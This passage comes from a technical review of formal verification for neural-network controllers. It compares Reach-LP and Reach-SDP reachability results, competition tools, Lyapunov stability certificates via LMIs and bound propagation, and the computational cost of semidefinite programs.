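| Reach-LP | 16 | 9.87 s | 19.87 | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 347.14 s | 19.35 | 670.26 s | 12 |

Neither paper explains the differences, but two changes to Reach-LP account for much of them. The conference version solved a linear program for every face, while the journal version used the closed form, which explains most of the gain in speed. To handle the actuator limits, the conference version cut off CROWN's upper line at the upper limit and its lower line at the lower limit. The journal version instead appended the two clipping layers from Reach-SDP to the network and relaxed them like any other ReLUs. Everett and colleagues warn that this can add conservatism, which fits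 the rise in error from 848 to 1,590.

The changes in Reach-SDP's results between the conference and journal versions remain unexplained. Its running time doubled on a different processor, and its error with 16 cells fell from 19.35 to 12, while its error on the whole set barely changed. The group may have retrained the controller or drawn new samples. In both versions, Reach-SDP is tighter than Reach-LP on an undivided set and at least 30 times slower. Splitting the set completely removes Reach-SDP's advantage in tightness in the conference figures, but in the journal figures Reach-LP's error remains almost three times as high.

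### How much of the error comes from the boxes

Both methods enclosed the states in an axis-aligned box after every step, which discards the relation between position and velocity. This accounts for part of the error in these tables, and that part is unrelated to the neurons.

A calculation shows how much drawing a box around the set after every step can loosen the bound. Near the origin, where no limits are active, the controller that the network imitates reduces to a linear rule, u ≈ −0.434p − 1.028v. Under this rule the true set loses about 81% of its area at every step. If a method starts from a square and bounds each step exactly, but draws a box around the result before the next step, its box after five steps has about 760 times the area of the box around the true set.

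Splitting the square into 16 cells and drawing one box around all the results lowers this ratio to about 62. A box's excess width is proportional to the width of the cell it came from, so dividing each side into four can reduce the area by a factor of 16 at most. The trained controller isn't this linear rule, and its output is initially at its limits, where boxes overestimate less. The figure of 760 therefore indicates only the order of magnitude.

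Splitting reduced Reach-SDP's area ratio from 208 to 13, a factor of 16, and Reach-LP's from 1,591 to 35, a factor of 45. This suggests that boxes caused most of Reach-SDP's remaining error, while Reach-LP also lost precision in relaxing the neurons and regained some of it with smaller cells. If so, the comparison understates the quadratic method's advantage in handling the network itself.

Everett and colleagues obtained smaller sets when they repeated a Reach-LP run with polygons of 8 and 35 sides, and the running time was proportional to the number of sides. They acknowledge that well-chosen directions would improve both methods and that they left out Reach-SDP's ellipsoids. They also propose bounding several steps at once, which would remove the intermediate boxes.

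### Partitioning and the number of states

In a closed loop, partitioning divides the set of initial states into cells. The method follows each cell through every time step and takes the union of the results. Smaller cells shorten the neurons' input intervals, which tightens the relaxation at each step.

Running time is proportional to the number of cells for both methods. Going from 1 to 16 cells multiplied it by 15.7 for Reach-SDP and by 15.5 for Reach-LP. A faster method can therefore gain precision by using more cells in the same time, and one that is 2,500 times faster can use 2,500 times as many.

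Those 2,500 cells give less precision as the number of state variables grows. With two variables, they cut each axis into 50 pieces, and with six, into fewer than four. With 270, they can halve only 11 axes and leave the other 259 whole. Cutting every axis into four pieces takes 16 cells in two dimensions, 4,096 in six, nearly 17 million in twelve, and a 163-digit number of cells in 270. At the 0.11 seconds per cell that Reach-LP needs for a six-state drone, 4,096 cells take about seven and a half minutes, and 17 million would take three weeks.

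A uniform grid also adds cells where they don't help. Everett and colleagues adapt a greedy alternative from work on single networks. It simulates sampled initial states and draws a box around the resulting states at each step. Then it repeatedly picks the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond those boxes and splits it in two. Once a cell's sets lie inside the boxes at every step, the procedure stops splitting it, because refining it can't shrink the union. This saves work, but the exponential growth remains when many state variables matter at once.

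Partitioning matters even more when computing backward from a target. Everett and colleagues also compute sets of states from which the controller is guaranteed to reach a target at the next step. These sets must be inner bounds, so a state is included only if every control value the relaxation allows leads to the target. When the relaxation is loose, few states qualify. On the double integrator, a coarse 2-by-2 grid left visible gaps in the computed set, and finer grids up to 16 by 16 filled most of them.

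### Deeper controllers and larger systems

To test the effect of depth, Everett and colleagues trained double-integrator controllers with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 5 neurons. Reach-SDP's running time seemed to grow exponentially, for reasons a later section explains, and passed 800 seconds at ten layers (50 neurons). Reach-LP took 0.6 to 0.74 seconds on every network. These times are the same in both papers and far above the 0.017 seconds in the journal's main table, so they probably come from the older version, which used a linear programming solver. The closed-form version should widen the gap with Reach-SDP.

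The depth test measured computation time but not tightness, so it doesn't show whether Reach-LP's sets for the ten-layer controller are still useful. On isolated random networks, the gap between the LP bound and the true value grew much faster with depth than DeepSDP's gap did, and the same may happen when a network controls a system.

The larger demonstrations also lack error figures. For the six-state drone with two layers of 32 neurons, Reach-LP computed 12 steps in 0.11 seconds, compared with 4.89 seconds in the conference version. Everett and colleagues show the boxes enclosing clusters of simulated states, with and without noise, and describe the bounds as meaningful over the 1.2 seconds of flight they cover. They report no error and no Reach-SDP run for this system. Hu and colleagues analysed a similar drone with a controller of the same size, but they used their own training data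 and a different kind of initial set, so the two results can't be compared directly.

The largest example is a model of a component of the International Space Station with 270 state variables and 3 control inputs. Reach-LP took about 25 seconds on a desktop computer. Everett and colleagues plot two of the 270 states and give no measure of looseness for the others. The example shows that Reach-LP can finish at this size, which no one has reported for Reach-SDP. If the bounds are too loose, partitioning can't fix them, for the reason given above.

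When the dynamics are nonlinear, Everett and colleagues do use semidefinite programming. For the Duffing oscillator, whose equation contains the cube of the position, the last step of Reach-LP is to maximise a polynomial. They introduce extra variables for products of states, which makes the polynomial quadratic, and relax the problem to a semidefinite program. The program stays small because it covers only the states and their products, while CROWN still handles the neurons. The resulting sets contain all the sampled states but are relatively loose.

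### Tools in the yearly competition

Since then, the most regular record of what such tools can do has come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition on verifying physical systems, with a category for neural-network controllers. The organisers run all the tools on the same hardware and deliberately don't rank them. The twelve benchmarks stayed the same from 2024 to 2026.

No semidefinite tool appears among the entrants of the last two years. In 2025, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, the participants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The 2026 edition, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, had the same tools without NNV. Their approaches to the network are:

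| Tool | How it bounds the network | Years |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of zonotopes | 2025, 2026 |
| CROWN-Reach | CROWN and α-CROWN | 2025, 2026 |
| immrax | CROWN | 2025, 2026 |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | 2025, 2026 |
| NNV | star sets | 2025 |

Two of the four tools in 2026 rely on linear bound propagation. CROWN-Reach follows the same principle as Reach-LP. It describes the system's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval for the remaining error, and combines them symbolically with CROWN's linear bounds, so the control stays a function of the state. It also splits the set of initial states and processes the parts in parallel on GPUs.

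The reports don't explain why semidefinite tools are absent, but the benchmarks suggest two reasons. Most of the systems are nonlinear and continuous-time, while Reach-SDP handles linear, discrete-time systems, and Hu and colleagues left nonlinear dynamics to future work. The controllers are also generally larger than those Reach-SDP has handled. The ones whose size the 2026 report gives have 60 to 512 hidden neurons, while the largest in the published Reach-SDP experiments had 64.

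As an indication of the current level, CORA proved 14 of 23 instances in 2026, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. The verdicts were the same as in 2025. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, holds only for an initial set cut to 40% of its width in each dimension. The hardest proved case with a full-size initial set and many states was a drone with 12 state variables, controlled by a network with three layers of 64 neurons. Its verification took 33 seconds for 50 control steps.

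One undecided instance is a spacecraft docking with another. Its dynamics are linear with four states, the kind of system Reach-SDP was designed for, but its controller has two layers of 256 tanh neurons. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew without limit, and the attempt ended after 95 seconds without a proof.

The navigation benchmark shows how much a controller's training can affect verification time. It has two controllers for the same robot, both with two layers of 64 ReLUs. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds. The standard one took 412 seconds, about 180 times as long, and CORA succeeded only by repeatedly splitting the set.

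## What can quadratic certificates prove about stability, and have linear methods caught up?

A reachable set covers a fixed number of steps, but a controller that balances a pendulum or keeps a car in its lane has to work indefinitely. Its designers want to know whether the system always settles at its resting point, which finite-step sets don't directly prove. If the set after ten steps lies inside the starting set, the system keeps returning to the starting set, but it might still circle the resting point forever.

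Control engineers prove that a system settles at a resting point by using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V(x) that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step from every state where V(x) ≤ 1, except the resting point, then every trajectory that starts in this set stays in it and converges to the resting point. The set is therefore part of the region of attraction, the starting states from which the system returns to rest. The proof examines only one step, so looseness in the bounds doesn't accumulate over time.

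### One inequality for the plant, the network and V

For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, whose level sets are ellipsoids. The next state is linear in x and the neurons' outputs, so V(x⁺) − V(x) is quadratic in them and linear in P. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) writes the required decrease as a single quadratic condition on the network's input and output. A solver can therefore search for P and the multipliers on the neurons' constraints in the same semidefinite program. LMIs became the standard tool for small controllers mainly because this program takes a trained network and returns both V and the proof.

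A system with one state and one neuron shows how this works. Let x⁺ = 1.2x − y with y = tanh(x). Without the neuron, the state grows by 20% per step. The textbook constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 can't prove stability, because it allows y = 0. But on the interval [−2.4, 2.4], tanh(x) always lies between 0.4x and x, which gives the tighter constraint (y − 0.4x)(x − y) ≥ 0. Then, with V = x²,

x² − (x⁺)² = 2(y − 0.4x)(x − y) + (y − 0.2x)² + 0.32x².

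So x² falls by at least 32% at every step, and every trajectory that starts in the interval converges to zero. A wider interval weakens the constraint because the lower line becomes flatter. A certificate exists as long as that line's slope exceeds 0.2, which holds for intervals that extend to |x| just under 5. Beyond that point the real system diverges, so the quadratic method is not conservative in this example.

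*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) extends this to whole networks. The user picks an interval for the inputs of the first layer, and interval arithmetic gives intervals for the deeper layers. Each neuron then gets its own pair of lines and one multiplier. Additional small LMIs keep the ellipsoid inside the region where the first-layer intervals hold. Wider intervals allow a larger ellipsoid but weaken the constraints, so Yin et al. suggest trying a range of widths and keeping the best result.

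The same framework can include nonlinear plants. It replaces a nonlinear part, a time delay or an uncertain component with an integral quadratic constraint, an inequality that holds for sums over time.

### The pendulum and the car

The main example is an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a motor limited to 0.7 Nm. Its states are angle and angular velocity. The controller, trained by reinforcement learning, has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. Yin and colleagues split the gravity term into a linear part and the remainder θ − sin θ, which they bound for angles within 0.73 radians (42°) of upright. The resulting ellipse lies within those angles.

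They plot the ellipse over simulated trajectories but don't report its area or the area of the region from which simulations return, so the size of the gap is unpublished. A torque calculation gives a rough idea of it. Gravity exerts a torque of 0.736 sin θ Nm, so the motor can push a resting pendulum straight back up only from within about 72° of upright. The certificate covers at most 42°. Some of that difference may come from the trained controller, which need not use the motor's full strength.

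The other example is a car at 28 m/s, with four states describing its position and heading relative to the lane. The controller is the same size, and the certificate allows for an uncertain steering actuator. Yin and colleagues tested an additional constraint that relates each neuron's input and output at one step to those at the next. It raised det(P⁻¹) from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as they state, so the region grew by a factor of about 1.9. The added constraint required a larger matrix P, with one more row and column for each of the 64 neurons. They report no comparison with simulation for the car.

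LMIs of this size solve quickly. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (2023) reports solve times for a linearised pendulum of uncertain length, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. Four versions of the LMI took 0.5 to 4.3 seconds and gave practically the same region, with an area of 1.56 (radians times radians per second).

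### Energy functions beyond the quadratic

A quadratic V can only certify ellipsoidal regions, and a true region of attraction rarely has that shape. Sum-of-squares programming still uses a semidefinite solver but lets V and the multipliers be polynomials. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) applied it to controllers much smaller than the one on the car.

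On the Duffing oscillator, with a controller of two layers of two ReLUs each, a fourth-degree Lyapunov function proved stability from every starting state. Linearising the plant and bounding its cubic term with a quadratic constraint proved stability only within a circle of radius 0.2. On an unstable plant with three states, controlled by five layers of five tanh neurons each, even a quadratic Lyapunov function gave a region of attraction close to the true one found by exhaustive search.

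Newton and Papachristodoulou also compared their method directly with LMIs on the pendulum, with the motor limit raised to 1 Nm and a different controller, again with five layers of five neurons. The LMI of Yin and colleagues had no solution. An LMI by Pauli and colleagues, which uses richer constraints across time steps, did find a region for the linearised pendulum. The fourth-degree V gave a visibly larger region, but Newton and Papachristodoulou publish only the plot. This larger region lies inside a box extending 0.3 radians and 1.4 radians per second on either side of the origin, so its area is at most 1.68.

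### Training V first and checking it afterwards

Linear methods can't search for P in the same way, because they need a fixed function to bound. So in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train V and the controller together, using states where V fails to fall as training examples. They try to prove stability only after training, which lets V be any function the verifier can bound. For systems with two states they mostly use a network with hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons, and for larger systems a quadratic function.

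The proof must show that for every state x in a box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the claimed region, or the next state stays in the box and V falls by at least a fixed fraction. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, treats the controller, the plant and V as one large computation. Its branch and bound splits the state box instead of the neurons, since these systems have few states. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that bound propagation can handle the resulting cells in parallel.

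Earlier work required V to fall across the whole box and then kept the largest level set inside it. Yang and colleagues show how conservative this is with the two-dimensional plant x⁺ = x + 0.1u, the controller u = −x and V = xᵀx on the box [−1, 1]². The older rule certifies the unit disc, with area 3.14, while theirs certifies the whole box, with area 4. On a planar drone the older rule failed altogether, because the attack always found states in the box where V rose.

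To compare verifiers, they also tested networks that Wu and colleagues had trained and verified with mixed-integer programming in 2023. On a cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, bound propagation took 129 seconds and mixed-integer programming took 448. On the pendulum, bound propagation was slower, at 11.3 seconds against 7.8, mostly because of start-up time.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, go further and train the networks on the linear bounds. Training splits the box wherever the bounds are loose, and the verifier later starts from the resulting cells. The table compares the methods on the same plants. "4 × 8" means four layers of eight neurons, and region sizes are volumes in each plant's own units.

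| Plant | States | Controller | Region, Wu | Region, Yang | Region, Shi | Time, Yang | Time, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 4 × 8 | 53.3 | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 4 × 8 | – | 187 | 458 | 25 s | 2.2 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 4 × 8 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 × 8 | 0.037 | – | 1.35 | – | 2.7 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | 2 × 8 | – | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.1 h | 49 s |
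| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | 2 × 8, plus observer | – | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

In the last row the controller has no direct access to the state, so a second network, the observer, estimates it from lidar readings. The estimation errors count as extra states. The region grew 164-fold, which in eight dimensions is a factor of only 1.9 along each axis. The proof used 2.7 billion cells, compared with 12 for the pendulum with the strong motor. Without the cells from training, the proof didn't finish in 12 hours.

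Part of the time saved in verification is lost to longer training. On the six-state drone, training and verification together took 1.5 hours for Shi and colleagues and 1.2 hours for Yang and colleagues. On the lidar drone, the totals were 2.8 and 9 hours, respectively.

### Continuous time

These results concern discrete-time systems. In continuous time, V must decrease along the direction of motion, so the verifier has to bound the product of V's gradient and the plant's velocity, and linear bounds handle products poorly. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, added tighter linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid to α,β-CROWN. On six benchmarks with two states, the extended verifier finished in 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas that much earlier work relied on, took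 between 114 and 39,265 seconds.

The advantage over dReal persists with more states, but proofs become slow. The cart-pole proof took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer. The verified region had a volume of 306. When Li and colleagues ran the method of Shi and colleagues, it succeeded in only one of five runs and verified a region with a volume of 0.93, which is smaller by a factor of about 4 along each axis.

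For the planar drone with six states, 58 hours of computation proved that trajectories can't leave a certain set, but not that they return to rest. Li and colleagues report larger regions without proof. For six states, the regions have up to 150,000 times the earlier volumes, and the evidence is that attacks found no counterexample. For a drone with 12 states, the evidence is a million simulated trajectories.

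### The neighbourhood of the origin

Near the resting point both V and its decrease approach zero, and a linear bound has no slack to work with. In the one-neuron example, x⁺ is close to 0.2x near zero, so the verifier must show that 0.04x² − x² ≤ 0 on a small cell [0, h]. If it relaxes the two squares separately, it replaces 0.04x² by the chord 0.04hx and x² by a tangent 2tx − t², which gives the upper bound

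t² + (0.04h − 2t)x.

At x = 0 the bound equals t², so t must be zero. The bound is then 0.04hx, which is positive for every other x in the cell, however many times the cell is halved. The quadratic certificate avoids this problem because it keeps x² as it is.

According to Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues left a small rectangle around the origin out of the verification. Li and colleagues instead leave out a small level set of V. They prove that every trajectory from the larger region enters this set in finite time and stays there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the origin. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) closes this gap by proving convergence separately near the origin, where the plant differs little from a simpler approximation. dReal or α,β-CROWN then checks the rest of the region.

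### Which results can be compared?

None of the bound-propagation papers includes an LMI run on its benchmarks. The closest thing to a classical baseline is in the planar drone benchmark, where Yang and colleagues plot slices of their region next to those of a linear controller with a quadratic Lyapunov function, but give no volume for the linear controller's region.

Yin et al. and Shi et al. use pendulums with the same mass and length, but the friction is 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and the time steps and motors also differ. The weak motor in Shi et al. delivers 0.75 Nm, just above gravity's maximum torque of 0.736 Nm, so it can hold the pendulum at any angle, while the 0.7 Nm motor in Yin et al. can't. This small difference helps explain why the certified region in Shi et al. fills 80% of a box that reaches nearly two full turns in each direction, while the one in Yin et al.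 stays within 42° of upright.

Another difference is that Yin and colleagues analyse an already trained network, while the linear route gets its large regions partly by training networks that are easy to verify. LMIs don't require such training, but they do require a quadratic V and a plant that is linear or whose nonlinear parts fit between known lines. Engineers still use LMIs to design controllers around networks. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) does so despite the added conservatism.

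Bound propagation has now proved stability for nonlinear plants with up to eight states, twice as many as in the car example, using energy functions that no LMI of this kind can use. It has not done so with larger controllers, since those in the table have 16 to 32 neurons, compared with 64 in the LMI examples of 2020.

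## Why does the cost grow so fast with the number of neurons?

Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021) argue in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* that, for large systems, control engineers can no longer treat a problem as solved once they have written it as a semidefinite program, a view the paper dates to the 1990s. On a regular computer, most general-purpose solvers can't handle a matrix with more than a few hundred rows or a problem with more than a few thousand constraints. A network with a few hundred neurons reaches both limits.

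### The size of the program

The certificate's matrix, M_in + M_mid + M_out, has N rows: one for each input, one for each hidden neuron and one for the constant 1. N grows with both depth and width, and six layers of 64 neurons give the same N as two layers of 192. In a control loop, Reach-SDP adds two rows per control signal for the clipping layers.

The cost also depends on m, the number of multipliers. Most of these come from the neurons. Each ReLU adds three under the exact constraints, and each tanh neuron adds nine under the fitted constraints of Khalife and colleagues. The input set adds few. Fazlyab and colleagues note that a box with n inputs satisfies 2n² − n quadratic constraints, but n of these describe it exactly, and the others didn't tighten the bounds in their tests.

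The largest network in the tanh benchmark had 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, so N = 40 + 384 + 1 = 425. There are nine multipliers per neuron, one per input, and the bound d, so m = 3,456 + 40 + 1 = 3,497. Both numbers are about as large as general-purpose solvers can handle.

### The cost of one iteration

The standard solvers use interior-point methods, which start from a rough solution and improve it step by step. The number of steps grows slowly. In the analysis of *Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Guaranteed Near-Linear Time Complexity* (2017), it grows with the square root of the problem's size and the logarithm of the required accuracy. The expensive part is the work within each step. Zheng and colleagues give its order as

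N³m + N²m² + m³ operations, and N² + m² numbers in memory.

At each step, the solver computes the changes to all m multipliers at once by solving m linear equations in m unknowns. Building these equations accounts for the first two terms. Each multiplier scales its own N-by-N constraint matrix, and the solver multiplies each of these by matrices that describe the current solution. A product of two N-by-N matrices takes about N³ operations, so m of them take N³m. The solver then computes an inner product over N² entries for every pair of multipliers, which takes N²m² operations. The results form the m-by-m Schur complement matrix, which the solver factors in m³ operations to solve the equations. The solver stores the current solution, which has N² entries, and the Schur complement matrix, which has m².

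The formula counts every entry of every matrix, but the constraint matrices are mostly zeros or have a simple structure, so a good solver can skip much of the work in the first two terms. The work on the table is harder to avoid. *RepLAB* (2019), which describes software for exploiting symmetry in semidefinite programs, cites an observation by Borchers and colleagues that factoring the table dominates the computation when m is much larger than N. The table also accounts for most of the computation in the method of *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small Treewidth* (2023).

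Doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles both N and m. The first two terms then grow 16-fold and the third eightfold, so the amount of computation should grow with the third to fourth power of the number of neurons. Measured times are consistent with this. In the tanh benchmark, four times as many neurons took 82 times as long, which is between 4³ = 64 and 4⁴ = 256. Khalife and colleagues tightened the intervals of the collision-avoidance networks with programs that each covered all the layers up to the one being bounded. The solver time per program rose from 0.03 seconds at the first hidden layer to 14.2 seconds at the sixth, a factor of about 470 for up to six times as many neurons. This is also between the third and fourth powers.

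### What coupling adds

The table shows the worked example with 40 inputs and 384 neurons for three sets of constraints. The operation counts, in billions per iteration, come from the formula.

| Constraints | m | N³m | N²m² | m³ | Memory for the m-by-m table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, two per neuron | 809 | 62 | 118 | 0.5 | 5 MB |
| Fitted, nine per neuron | 3,497 | 268 | 2,200 | 43 | 98 MB |
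| Fitted, plus a slope constraint for every pair | 77,033 | 5,900 | 1,070,000 | 457,000 | 47 GB |

Between the first two rows, N stays the same, m grows by a factor of 4.3, and the measured time grows by a factor of 21, a little more than the square of 4.3. The tighter description of tanh therefore increases the time by much more than the ratio of nine constraints to two.

The last row adds all 73,536 pairs among 384 neurons. The matrix M still has 425 rows, but the table no longer fits in the memory of an ordinary desktop computer. With full coupling, m grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the work of factoring the table grows with the sixth power of that number, and the memory to store the table grows with the fourth. *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) reports the same growth rates for matrix completion, the problem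 of filling in a matrix's missing entries. In that paper, a standard solver ran out of memory at N of about 800 on a workstation with 16 GB.

Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that coupling all neurons is infeasible even for medium-sized networks. Khalife and colleagues couple neurons only within blocks of at most ten ReLUs, but even that takes a lot of computation. A block of ten needs a 20-by-20 symmetric matrix of multipliers and a second matrix of the same size that keeps the first within its allowed range. Each matrix has 210 independent entries, so there are about 42 unknowns per neuron instead of three.

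Coupling probably also explains why Reach-SDP's running time appeared to grow exponentially with depth in a test by Everett and colleagues. The published version of Reach-SDP includes a constraint for every pair of neurons. As the controller grows from one to ten layers of five neurons, N rises from 10 to 55 and m from 53 to about 1,500, so the N²m² term grows about 24,000-fold. This growth is polynomial, but over ten layers it is steep enough to look exponential.

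### A classifier with 65,000 neurons

The largest network in the Euclidean comparison by Chiu and colleagues has 65,546 neurons, counting pixels and outputs. Its certificate matrix would have 65,537 rows and take 34 GB to store densely in double precision (eight bytes per number). The network's 2.47 million parameters take 20 MB in the same format.

An interior-point method needs several matrices of this size, plus the m-by-m table. With three multipliers for each of the 62,464 hidden neurons, the table alone takes 281 GB. Factoring it would take about two hours per iteration at a trillion operations per second. Factoring is the smallest of the three terms.

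Solvers that avoid the table still have to store the N-by-N matrix. *Accelerated first-order methods for a class of semidefinite programs* (2022) tested SCS, a general solver that takes many fast steps instead of a few slow ones. With a matrix of order about 10,000, SCS used more than 70 GB and didn't finish one iteration within the time limit. At order 100,000, both SCS and ProxSDP, another general solver, ran out of memory. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit for semidefinite verification at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

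### Why bound propagation is cheaper

Linear bound propagation works layer by layer, without building a matrix for the whole network. CROWN runs a backward pass for every hidden neuron and for the output, multiplying a row of coefficients by one weight matrix per layer. The rows for a layer's n neurons form an n-by-n matrix, and passing it back through each earlier layer takes one matrix product, or n³ operations. In a network with L layers of n neurons, the first layer's matrix passes through no earlier ReLU layers and the last layer's passes through L − 1, so the total number of products grows with L². This gives CROWN's stated complexity, on the order of L²n³ operations.

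For six layers of 64 neurons, CROWN needs about 9 million operations for the entire analysis, while the semidefinite program with fitted constraints needs more than 2 trillion per interior-point iteration. Their growth rates differ less. Doubling the width multiplies CROWN's operation count by eight, as it does the smallest term in the semidefinite program's count. Doubling the depth multiplies CROWN's count by four and the semidefinite program's by 8 to 16. Most of CROWN's advantage at moderate sizes therefore comes from a much lower starting count.

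Graphics processors widen the gap between linear relaxations and quadratic-constraint certificates. They are built for the matrix products that linear relaxations use, and they can process many images, input cells or branches in one batch. If the coefficient matrix for a wide layer doesn't fit in memory, the program can bound the neurons in smaller groups. The interior-point methods used for quadratic-constraint certificates factor a large dense matrix, which a graphics processor can do only if the matrix fits in its memory. These methods also generally need double precision, because their equations become nearly degenerate close to the optimum, and many graphics processors are much slower in double precision than in single precision.

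### Overhead that isn't inherent

Some published times have little to do with the growth described above. In the main double-integrator comparison, Reach-SDP took 42.57 seconds for a controller with ten neurons. It solved 20 programs, one for each of four faces at each of five time steps, so each took about two seconds. The matrix in each program has only 15 rows, and even with all the pairwise constraints there are about 113 multipliers. An iteration therefore takes around 5 million operations, which a desktop processor does in milliseconds, so most of the two seconds was probably overhead.

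The modelling language probably accounts for some of the running time. Everett and colleagues wrote the programs in CVXPY, which translates a problem from near-mathematical notation into a form the solver accepts each time. Replacing Reach-LP's small linear programs with the closed form removed a similar translation step and cut the time on the six-state drone from 2.375 seconds to 0.110.

The cost also grows with the number of programs. Reach-SDP solves one per face and time step, although only M_out differs between faces. The interval tightening by Khalife and colleagues solves 125 programs for a layer of 50 neurons, two per neuron and 25 for the extra directions. At 14.2 seconds each, the programs for the sixth layer would take about half an hour in sequence, but they are independent, so Khalife and colleagues ran them in parallel.

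The third source is treating the matrix as dense. Without coupling, no constraint links neurons in non-adjacent layers, so the entries of M for those pairs are always zero. In the worked case, about 60% of the entries are zero for this reason, and the share rises with depth. Solvers that exploit this pattern avoid much of the work.

Overhead also inflates the running times of linear relaxations. In the same tanh benchmark, α-CROWN took about 22 seconds on six-layer networks, although its 20 optimisation steps need perhaps a billion operations. A fair comparison of the two approaches on small controllers would have to exclude overhead from both.

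### From an approximate solution to a proof

An interior-point solver stops when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, often between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, so its solution isn't exact. This error matters for a certificate, which is supposed to be a proof, though it makes no difference for most engineering problems.

The error matters because, at the smallest provable d, the largest eigenvalue of M_in + M_mid + M_out is 0, the highest value a valid certificate allows. If it were lower, the solver could reduce d further. In the earlier one-neuron example, which proves y ≤ 1, suppose the solver returns the same multipliers with d = 0.999999. The largest eigenvalue then rises to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which a typical tolerance accepts. But the neuron outputs exactly 1 when x = 1, so the claimed bound is false.

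A short repair step fixes this. First, set any slightly negative multiplier to zero. Then compute an upper limit λ on the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, and use the intervals to find a number R² that the squared length of v, the vector of inputs, neuron outputs and the constant 1, can't exceed. If λ is positive, the argument that proves the original certificate now gives

c·f(x) ≤ d + λR².

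In the example, R² = 3, so the repaired bound is 1 again. The repair adds one eigenvalue computation, which is small compared with solving the program.

The repair adds little to the bound when the neuron outputs are small. For the 384 tanh neurons and 40 inputs, R² is at most 425, so a violation of 10⁻⁶ adds 0.0004. ReLU outputs can be much larger. If 300 ReLUs can each reach 1,000, then R² is about 3 × 10⁸, and a violation of 10⁻⁸ adds 3. One can instead build in a small margin from the start by constraining all the matrix's eigenvalues to lie below a small negative number.

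Khalife and colleagues checked their fitted tanh constraints with a tool that can account for rounding, but left floating-point errors in the rest of the verification to future work.

Bound propagation has a milder version of the problem, because stopping its optimisation early leaves the proof valid and only rounding errors can invalidate it. In single precision each operation has a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and these errors add up over the layers, so a bound that satisfies its limit by a tiny margin may be wrong. Rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down removes the risk.

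### Removing stable neurons

The easiest way to shrink a semidefinite program is to leave out the ReLUs that interval arithmetic shows to be always inactive or always active. Khalife and colleagues delete the inactive ones from the network and replace the active ones with the identity, so only the remaining, unstable neurons need quadratic constraints. An always-active neuron's output is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so its row can also be removed from the matrix.

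Eliminating stable neurons saves a lot of computation because the work grows so steeply with the number of neurons. For a ReLU network with the same 40 inputs, but with 384 neurons and three multipliers per neuron, N is 425 and m is 1,193. If half of the neurons are stable, N falls to 233 and m to 617, and the N²m² term shrinks by a factor of 12. The bound can also become tighter, because a stable neuron no longer has a relaxation.

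The benefit of stable neurons shrinks as the input set grows, because fewer neurons remain stable. In the first layer, a neuron is stable if its input at the centre of the box is further from zero than ε times the sum of its absolute weights. Suppose that sum is 10 for every neuron and the inputs at the centre follow a standard normal distribution. Then about 8% of the neurons are unstable at ε = 0.01, 38% at 0.05, 68% at 0.1 and nearly all of them at 0.3.

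In deeper layers, interval arithmetic gives intervals that are too wide, so some neurons that are actually stable appear unstable and stay in the program. Tighter intervals would remove these neurons, but the tightest ones come from semidefinite programs, and solving those takes up part of the time saved.

Pruning therefore works best for image classifiers under tiny perturbations. Controllers benefit less because their certificates usually have to cover a large region of states, where many neurons switch on and off. Tanh controllers don't benefit at all, since a tanh neuron is never exactly linear on an interval, so its constraints can never be pruned.

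## How far have sparsity, faster solvers and hybrid methods moved the limit?

Removing stable neurons helps only when the input set is small. Most other work on scaling keeps the neurons and changes how the semidefinite program handles its large matrix. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) reported that DeepSDP could handle roughly 5,000 neurons. Quadratic constraints have since helped verify a network with 65,000 neurons, but the method used does not solve a semidefinite program for the whole network.

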